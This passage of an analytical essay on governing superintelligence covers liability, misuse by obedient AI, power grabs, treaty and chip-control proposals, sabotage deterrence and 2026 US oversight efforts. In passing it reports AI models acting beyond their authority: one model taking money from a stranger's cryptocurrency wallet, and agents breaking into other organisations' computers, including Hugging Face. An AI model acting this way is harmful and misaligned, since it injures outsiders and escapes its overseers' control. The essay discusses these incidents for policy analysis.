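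Greenblatt finds it plausible that ordinary measures would be enough. Developers would fix faults as they found them, check that the fixes had really worked, and be open enough for outsiders to check too. But this would slow companies down and perhaps require some targeted government intervention. He can easily imagine nobody doing it, and compares this possible failure to the early response to COVID, when China might have prevented the pandemic but covered up the outbreak instead.

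He also describes how market pressure could favour the wrong fix. A developer might train a model until the incidents people had noticed became rare, without removing their cause. Customers would see fewer incidents, so they would reward this as much as a real solution, and the remaining failures might be rarer but more severe.

Customers also have less reason to care about harm to strangers. A user who got a good result might never learn that the model had paid for it from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, as one of OpenAI's models did. The wallet's owner could in principle sue, but would first have to find out who had spent the money.

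Liability is also a weak deterrent against very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could spend $2 billion to remove a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the safeguard is worth far more to society than it costs. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, which makes its own expected loss only $1 billion, so it would do better financially to skip the safeguard. A law could require developers to insure themselves for more than they are worth, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion, and after a full loss of control there might be no courts left to award damages.

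The market and the courts probably do well with faults that hurt an identifiable person who notices the harm and can prove it. They are much weaker against hidden faults and disasters too large for the company to pay for, which matter most for superintelligence. According to Transformer, Russell similarly believes that people can make AI safe but won't get safe AI without regulation.

### Aligned systems in dangerous hands

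The formula counts it as a success if every developer uses a method that works, but people could still use an obedient superintelligence to do great harm. A one-in-ten chance of such harm in that case would add about 0.08 to the chance of disaster in the optimist's world with government, and only about 0.02 in the pessimist's, where a working superintelligence is much less likely to exist. People should therefore worry more about who will use superintelligence as the technical prospects improve.

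Barak thinks an aligned AI should follow a detailed written specification and turn to higher moral principles only where the specification leaves gaps. He accepts that somebody could write a specification for causing the maximum possible harm. A method that reliably makes AI follow its specification would make it follow that one too.

He therefore puts more weight on catching dangerous users than on refusing them. Someone seeking forbidden help from an AI has to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection every time they try. If a monitor had a 5% chance of flagging each request, independently of the others, someone who needed 50 requests would have only about an 8% chance of going unnoticed. But monitoring works only while a company runs the AI and can see the requests, so it can't catch someone who downloads a model and runs it at home. Wider monitoring would also make it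 easier for governments to spy on everyone else.

Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute goes further in *ASI existential risk* (2025), arguing that alignment is the wrong main goal. He thinks the basic danger is the power a superintelligence confers, whoever controls it. Deep knowledge of nature is useful for both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics, for example, made possible much of modern medicine and electronics, but also nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would speed up such discoveries and greatly reduce the expertise people need to use them.

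An aligned system might refuse to help with a weapon, but Nielsen does not expect such refusals to last. Armies will not accept an AI that withholds dangerous knowledge, and many people who publish their models freely won't either. Anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public. The biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars to make one such model far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic agent. Unless a single organisation dominated the rest, several groups would end up with superintelligences that served conflicting aims.

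People who would use such help exist, though they have mostly been incompetent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian Nielsen cites, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that AI will give such groups the competence they have lacked.

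Alignment work may also bring the danger closer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots polite enough to be sold as products, which contributed to ChatGPT's success and the investment that followed. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", because companies pay for it as part of making a better product. Stopping dangerous technologies from spreading is not comparably profitable, so it gets too little money and talent. He concludes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similar more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

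His argument depends on whether some cheap, easily made technology could kill most people. Nobody knows of one or can rule one out. It also depends on attackers staying ahead of defenders. Kokotajlo mostly expects the better-funded side to win because it will have better AI, but he makes an exception for biological weapons, where one successful attack might be impossible to contain. Restraint sometimes works too. Some of the scientists pursuing "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from reversed molecules, publicly abandoned the work after concluding that it could cause mass extinctions.

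Nielsen argues convincingly that alignment is not enough. His claim that alignment research has done net harm is much harder to support, because it requires knowing how much sooner superintelligence will arrive because of that research and what people would have done with the extra time. He still does not want anyone to build unaligned systems. He compares alignment to a swimmer's strong arms, which she probably needs to reach the Olympics, though she would get slower if she trained nothing else.

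Much of the work he finds neglected is ordinary government work. States can control the equipment that makes DNA, require suppliers to screen customers' orders, and pay for police and intelligence services. An official doesn't need to understand AI to check whether a supplier screens its orders. These measures would be useful whether *s* is high or low, so states can adopt them before the argument about alignment is settled.

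### Seizing power with an obedient AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that whoever controls superintelligence could use it to seize power. They argue that this danger probably comes before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because a takeover is easier when the AI is helping people who already have a lot of power. An AI well short of superintelligence might be enough for such a takeover. Nobody could then ask a later, wiser system to restore the balance of power, because the same people would control it.

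Kokotajlo argues that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become dictator of his own country, whereas a superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics. One to three companies might do most of the world's work with AIs whose values they had chosen in private. A slight bias in a popular chatbot could also swing an election undetected.

One safeguard is to train the AI to refuse unconstitutional orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance what an AI should do if it has instructions to obey both the American constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Somebody has to decide how sure the AI must be before it refuses. An elected government cannot rely on an AI that refuses too readily, but one that hardly ever refuses would make a coup much easier.

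Barak leans toward obedience. He accepts that his approach would rule out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, who overrode his chain of command on moral grounds. But he does not want purely literal obedience. The logician Kurt Gödel claimed to have found a contradiction in the American constitution that would permit a dictatorship, and Barak wants an AI that could see such a loophole but would be reasonable enough not to use it. This deals with a would-be dictator who relies on a legal trick, but it is less clear what the AI should do when the people with the authority to write its specification change it.

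Government may be the only body strong enough to restrain a company with a superintelligence, but it is also one of the most likely places for a seizure of power to start. EleutherAI points out that a regulator able to halt all AI development would itself need huge centralised power. Zvi reports that some critics of Kokotajlo's plan regard controls on computing power as a step toward dictatorship. Zvi replies that a large problem can justify real restrictions without making a country authoritarian. He is right about restrictions in general, but the risk of authoritarianism depends heavily on who can use them and who can take them away.

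Under the formula, a higher *h* would be pure gain, but a citizen might reasonably prefer a somewhat lower *h* if it came with checks from courts and a legislature. Openness would reduce this conflict a little. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish exactly which values they train into their AIs, which would make it harder to insert a hidden loyalty to a chief executive or a president.

### Which problems can wait for aligned AI

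A sceptic might answer that all these problems can wait, because nothing else will matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and an aligned superintelligence can solve the remaining problems better than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They see little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster, and they think dangers from nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for AI to help with them.

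A power grab could happen before AI is good enough to prevent one. Other problems have to be dealt with early because they require treaties and new institutions, which take years to negotiate, and a superintelligence might not speed that up much. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so the people who will decide how to use the first superintelligence may already be in office when it arrives.

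Governments may also be poorly equipped to use an aligned superintelligence, because their own rules could bar departments from consulting it. In 2025, civil servants in sensitive jobs in America and Britain could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends changing the purchasing and secrecy rules in advance and training staff early.

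Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first and taking everything, and its rival has a 20% chance. If they agreed to split the benefits 80 to 20 instead, each would get the same amount on average without the risk of ending up with nothing, which most people would prefer. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to make that deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very difficult, and their argument doesn't give the winner a reason to keep its word.

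The same reasoning applies inside a country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no individual or small group should be able to take complete control of their government, and could support laws to prevent it. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain that kind of power, those people will have more reason to oppose the laws and more power to do so.

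## Stopping or slowing development if a solution cannot be assumed

People who doubt that researchers will find a safe method in time have to ask more of governments than people who expect one. Governments would have to keep every company and country, perhaps for decades, from building something that could bring its owner enormous wealth and power. It seems odd to trust diplomats to achieve this while having so little faith that engineers can find a safe method.

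The position is consistent, though. A pessimist doesn't have to think that a halt is likely, only that it is the best chance left, and in the failure model above, the power to halt becomes more valuable as the odds of a technical solution fall. Stopping someone from training a superintelligence may also be easier than approving one, because an inspector might only have to count computer chips rather than judge a mind she cannot follow. The chips are expensive, only a few companies make them, and thousands of them in one building use enough electricity to be noticed.

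This defence works only as long as halting development requires nothing more than counting. But AI also improves through better algorithms, which nobody can count, and somebody has to judge whether it is safe to continue before a halt can end.

### Carlsmith's three factors

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three abilities that people need if they are to develop advanced AI safely. (He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself.)

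- *Safety progress* is the ability to build each new level of AI capability safely.
- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a particular development would be.
- *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer, slow or stop development when safety requires it.

If the safety work for the next generation of models takes three years and developers could build that generation in one, they have to delay it by two years, and only risk evaluation can reveal that gap. Having AI do the safety research shortens the delay but does not remove it. Carlsmith thinks opponents of such restraint often avoid this logic. Some accept that human survival might realistically depend on a slowdown but still reject one, and he says that if survival does depend on it, their position amounts to "our plan is to die".

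A company can restrain itself without anyone else's consent, either by "burning a lead", which means using its advantage over rivals to do safety work, or by dropping out of the race. But a three-month lead allows only three months of that work, and dropping out leaves the company's rivals as dangerous as before. A government can make all the companies in its own country slow down together, though agreement between countries is much harder. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about slowing down within one country, and considers it natural to make a company prove its case to a neutral third party before it takes a meaningful risk of killing everyone.

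### Whether rival countries have to race

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does, so both rush and end up worse off than if neither had. Carlsmith argues it may be more like a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects his partner to run off after a hare should chase a hare too. If each expects the other to keep hunting the stag, neither has a reason to leave.

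In his example, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Suppose, using invented values, that the country values a surviving world that it leads at 1, one that its rival leads at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75, and extinction at 0. If the rival is rushing, getting there first is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and coming second is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the country should rush. If the rival is going slowly, rushing is still worth 0.5, but going slowly is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, so the country should go slowly too, even without a treaty requiring it.

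A government's choice also depends on its beliefs and ambitions. A government that values a shared world at only 0.5 gets 0.45 from going slowly, so it rushes whatever its rival does. A government that thinks the risk of extinction is imaginary does the same. Persuading such a government that the danger is real could do as much good as a treaty, and assuming that it will refuse could help cause the refusal.

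A country willing to slow down still needs to know what its rival is doing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact between the two countries could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and brakes that each side could enforce. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

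### What a delay costs

Stopping or slowing development would do some harm even if every country complied fully. A safe superintelligence might cure diseases and help prevent other catastrophes, so people it could have saved would die during the delay. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1% a year. He estimates that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

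The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and puts their yearly risk of death at 2.5%, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. On that basis Bostrom supports a slowdown of a few years at most.

In a hypothetical case, the risk from misaligned AI starts at 20%, and each year of research removes a fifth of what is left. At Bostrom's figure, waiting stops being worthwhile after three years, when the remaining risk is still about 10%. At Carlsmith's figure for individual deaths, it stops after eight years, with about 3% remaining, and at his figure for civilisation as a whole, after 17 years, with less than 0.5% remaining. People who fully agree about the technical problem can therefore disagree by more than a decade about how long a pause should last, mostly because they disagree about how much future generations count.

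Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight, and expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would wait at least a few years, possibly much longer. But he criticises campaigners who would keep a ban in place until somebody proves AI is safe. If research has nearly stopped reducing the risk, further waiting may do more harm than good.

### A draft treaty

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence. The draft articles appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues defend the plan in a shorter conference paper of the same name. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple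 of years to catch up.

The two countries would therefore lead a coalition that tried to bring in everyone else. At first, they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body would run the agreement from day to day, and either country could veto its decisions.

The main limits apply to training. Developers can measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and the draft sets these rules:

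| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer hands over its code and data, uses only listed techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, to modify an existing model | Banned |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would have covered a model already public in 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They call their numbers guesses and would let the technical body change them.

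The coalition can enforce the limits only if it knows where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The threshold is based on how long a violation would take. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

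Tracking new chips should be easier than finding old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

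At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, monitor power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the work that operators reported. One of the simpler ideas is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, training a model needs much faster links between chips than running a finished one, so a site with slow cables could serve customers but could hardly train anything large. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

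The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues dislike this, but limits on chips alone would still let people make AI more capable through better algorithms. Countries would ban or monitor research that made general AI systems significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases, would continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

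Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The Council could order a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If a country kept breaking the rules, members could first impose sanctions and eventually take "protective actions", which they would justify as self-defence.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers would need a record of success over several years and an established consensus that their methods work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to proceed with due caution. Meeting these conditions might take decades.

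### Where the treaty could fail

Better algorithms are the greatest threat to the plan. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years. Sixteen chips that would need two years to train it today could then do so in nine days. A few months later, the training would take too little computation to need approval. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues say would be wrong even if it worked.

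Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for a rogue developer, using an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. If the leading developer stops and a rogue one continues with a tenth of the leader's computing power, the rogue catches up in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it takes about four and a half years. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from five to 14 months, so a developer with a tenth of the computing power could need anywhere from about one and a half to four years.

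A halt would probably slow this progress, since researchers need chips for experiments too. But occasional breakthroughs are much bigger than the average advance. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation to about a seventh, or around two years of normal progress.

Hidden sites are a smaller problem by themselves. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A secret site with 1,000 H100s could break the ban by performing 10^24 operations in about 12 days, but this would only produce a model like those of 2025. A run a hundred times larger would take the site more than three years. The danger comes from combining hidden chips with better algorithms, and a government is well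 placed to hide both. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned such weapons.

Another weakness of the draft is that a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole Council, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Each could still watch the other with spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious. But the right to inspect is of little use if it can be blocked in the two countries where it matters most.

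Another part of the plan is out of date. When MIRI's team wrote the draft in 2025, running existing models did not seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer. METR estimates that AI has since become the main cause of faster progress at Anthropic. If finished models can discover better algorithms, inspectors have to check what those models are working on as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues had warned that waiting would make such checks necessary, and that they would be more intrusive and might become impossible.

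Restarting development would bring back the problem that counting chips was supposed to avoid. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator that does not build AI and can keep the company's secrets. Carlsmith doubts that this would work between rivals. If the United States wanted approval for a new model, it would have to show an international body how the model worked, and it would assume that the body's Chinese staff would pass this on, helping any secret Chinese project. The countries could instead share everything, but the leading country would be unlikely to agree.

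Carlsmith estimates that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips. He thinks a pause of several decades may fail because algorithms are hard to control. He would therefore allow alignment research on real AI systems during the halt, including research by AI, and let developers advance one level at a time as they met the standard for each. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to raise human intelligence first and then have the enhanced people solve alignment, an approach Carlsmith expects would usually take more than a decade.

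Delaying development by a few years would be valuable if researchers knew how to use the time, but nearly worthless if Yudkowsky is right that nobody now alive is clever enough to do the safety work.

### Outright prohibition

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. In September 2026, the campaigner Andrea Miotti renewed the call in the *Time* article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urging governments to act at once instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

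A short demand to prohibit superintelligence is easier to explain to voters than a treaty with an inspectorate and a list of approved techniques, but it is harder to enforce as it stands. Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will be superintelligent, so every developer could claim that its next model would fall just short. A government that waited for clear proof would act only after somebody had broken the law, when it might be too late. To work, a prohibition has to forbid an earlier step that inspectors can measure, which again requires limits on training and registers of chips.

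Some campaigners would also steer development toward safer kinds of AI. Carlsmith describes a proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, to give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and build "tool AI" instead. Aguirre hopes such tools could provide most of the benefits people want. Carlsmith likes the idea of steering but suspects people would have to give up more than Aguirre expects. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call in *Statement* but asked for practical solutions.

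### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might also hold each other back without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A country that saw a rival about to build superintelligence would fear for its own survival and sabotage the project. It might use an insider or a cyberattack, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence.

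Hendrycks and his co-authors think a crude version of this deterrence already exists, because training the most advanced models requires large and obvious facilities. They propose making it more stable by building data centres far from cities, agreeing which projects count as threatening, and setting out clearly how responses would escalate. They also propose keeping AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and building up their own country's chip industry.

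Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, takes the idea of deterrence seriously but doubts most of its assumptions. Deterrence works only if each government believes its rivals understand what superintelligence would mean, will notice an attempt to build it, and will risk a war to stop it. North Korea got nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. A nuclear test is also unmistakable, whereas governments could argue for months about whether a new model was nearly superintelligent. They would be tempted to decide it was not.

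Carlsmith also doubts that limited attacks would achieve much. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect well-resourced sabotage to delay a project by something like months, but a developer with good backups could start again. Sabotage by insiders would get harder as AI took over more of the work and the checking, as would cyberattacks once companies defended themselves seriously. Missile strikes on many data centres would probably work, but they could start a nuclear war. He also finds the arrangement dangerously unstable, because it would collapse if one country developed a good enough defence.

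Sabotage might be more useful for backing up a treaty. Carlsmith suggests that countries could put approved data centres where others could destroy them, so that a country would gain little by expelling inspectors. Inspectors could also settle some disputes about what a rival was building before anyone attacked.

### What developers say and do

Developers have moved much closer to this position in 2026, at least in their public statements. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Anthropic called for the option to pause in June, and that days later OpenAI's leaders published a post asking for an international body that could slow frontier development. The same post listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals, which The Decoder found somewhat awkward.

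In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A comment published with the statement warned that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

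In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons are that AI is speeding up AI research and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about alignment, but that even one or two extra years now could greatly reduce the risk.

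Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing development rather than halting it. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

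Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call to slow frontier development. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that major developers supported it but policymakers' reactions were mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race would benefit the company in the lead, which is a good reason to let someone else set the pace, although it doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger.

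The record of voluntary pauses supports Karpf. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 showed that a leading company can stop, but nothing obliged its rivals to stop too. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause even if others did not. Such a promise is hardest to keep when a company's rivals are close behind, which is also when the public most needs it kept. The company can also withdraw it. A legal duty on every developer would remove much of the competitive pressure, and no company could cancel it alone.

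In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed this. But he also wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and that set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's later proposal for limits on capability has a similar aim.

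Amodei's argument therefore still depends on a technical solution. A speed limit gives researchers longer to find one, but if they fail, a slower company still builds superintelligence without it, only later. His promise to stop deals with that case only if both Anthropic and its competitors recognise the failure in time.

### The case against restraint

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the view of the future behind all these plans. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that such technologies may improve quickly, but people and organisations take decades to change how they work, so the effects arrive slowly enough to manage. They do not expect a sudden superintelligence that escapes human control. They also distinguish intelligence from power, and think people can limit how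 much power they give AI through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and restricted access.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm whoever has the technology. For instance, governments would help people secure their software and prepare for epidemics. They think that restricting AI to a few approved developers would be difficult to enforce and could make the world more fragile, because everyone would depend on those developers and on the restrictions holding.

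Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption is well supported for hospitals, courts and most businesses, but weak for AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to wait for society to adopt them either. Still, people repaired the damage of 2026 by ordinary means, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

Scher and colleagues reply that resilience is good but not enough, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper than any defence against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have an advantage at first. This reply is strong if AI becomes far more capable within a few years, but weaker if progress is slower, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

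Other opponents accept that superintelligent AI is dangerous but worry about the powers needed to stop it. Governments would need a system of surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself" to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede some risk of abuse, but argue that the present course is worse because an aligned superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. Their case is good for the register of chips, which would hardly affect anyone who does not own a data centre. It is much weaker for tracking researchers from job to job, and governments would need more of this kind of power as algorithms improved.

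If democratic countries are ahead, a halt could also give authoritarian ones time to catch up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too ready to dismiss this risk, because a permanent dictatorship armed with superintelligence would also be a catastrophe. How much the risk should count against a halt depends partly on whether the leading countries would use their lead to be careful. The break-ins of 2026 happened at American companies, though those companies also disclosed them.

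## What governments have so far done to oversee AI developers

To oversee AI developers, a government needs the legal power to inspect a model and stop it, and staff expert enough to judge what they find. It must also act before the model does lasting harm and be independent of the companies it oversees. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, expert testers with no legal right to inspect a model learn only what the company chooses to show them. As of December 2026, the European Union has the strongest legal powers, Britain has some of the best testers, and the United States, home of the leading companies, relies mostly on those companies' promises.

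### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

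The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training as well as in use. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
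- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

A company that breaks the Accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to police themselves", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. The Accord leaves open the possibility that its measures could later become law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

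The Accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

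The auditors will therefore start work before the standards exist, and each company will write its own rules. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its rules but has no authority to say that they are too weak. The company also chooses the auditor, who reports to its board. Musk approvingly described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", since the alternative was companies grading only their own.

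That same week provided examples of self-policing both working and failing. On 28 September OpenAI held back a planned model, Astra 6.1, because it had failed the company's own safety standards. The next day, as Basu recounts, the New York Times revealed that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers, and that executives had dismissed the concerns. An outside auditor might have made those warnings harder to ignore. In the failure model above, the Accord could raise the chance that developers use a safe method unprompted, but it does almost nothing to raise the chance that government can make a holdout comply.

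### The American government's own testers

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department, is the federal body that tests advanced AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

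Testers who are close to the president might have more influence, since companies listen to him. But Trump has called the danger from AI a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Testers who report to him, and whose findings are not published, would find it hard to contradict him.

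The administration does more than the Accord suggests. Senator Josh Hawley said in September that it was already testing advanced AI informally. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. An informal approval process may stop a dangerous model, because few companies want a fight with the White House. But it lasts only as long as the president wants it to, and the public cannot check what standard he applies.

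### Bills in Congress

Senate majority leader John Thune, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated the most ambitious attempt at a federal AI law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' account of the bill. It would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge this in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and they published no text of the bill.

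Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by the end of September, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

In the House, the broadest early bill came from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have made large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk, and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Such an order could meet Rost's requirement that people be able to use their own abilities to stop an AI.

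Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up testing for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
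| MONITOR | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A licence before any advanced model is released |
| SAFE (a discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties, and limits on the pace of development |

SAFE comes closest to what an inspector of superintelligence would need. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, which matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that no customer had access to. The regulator could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight of AI research, and so forbid fully automated research. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, so the owner of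 a cryptocurrency wallet that a model stole from would have a clearer claim.

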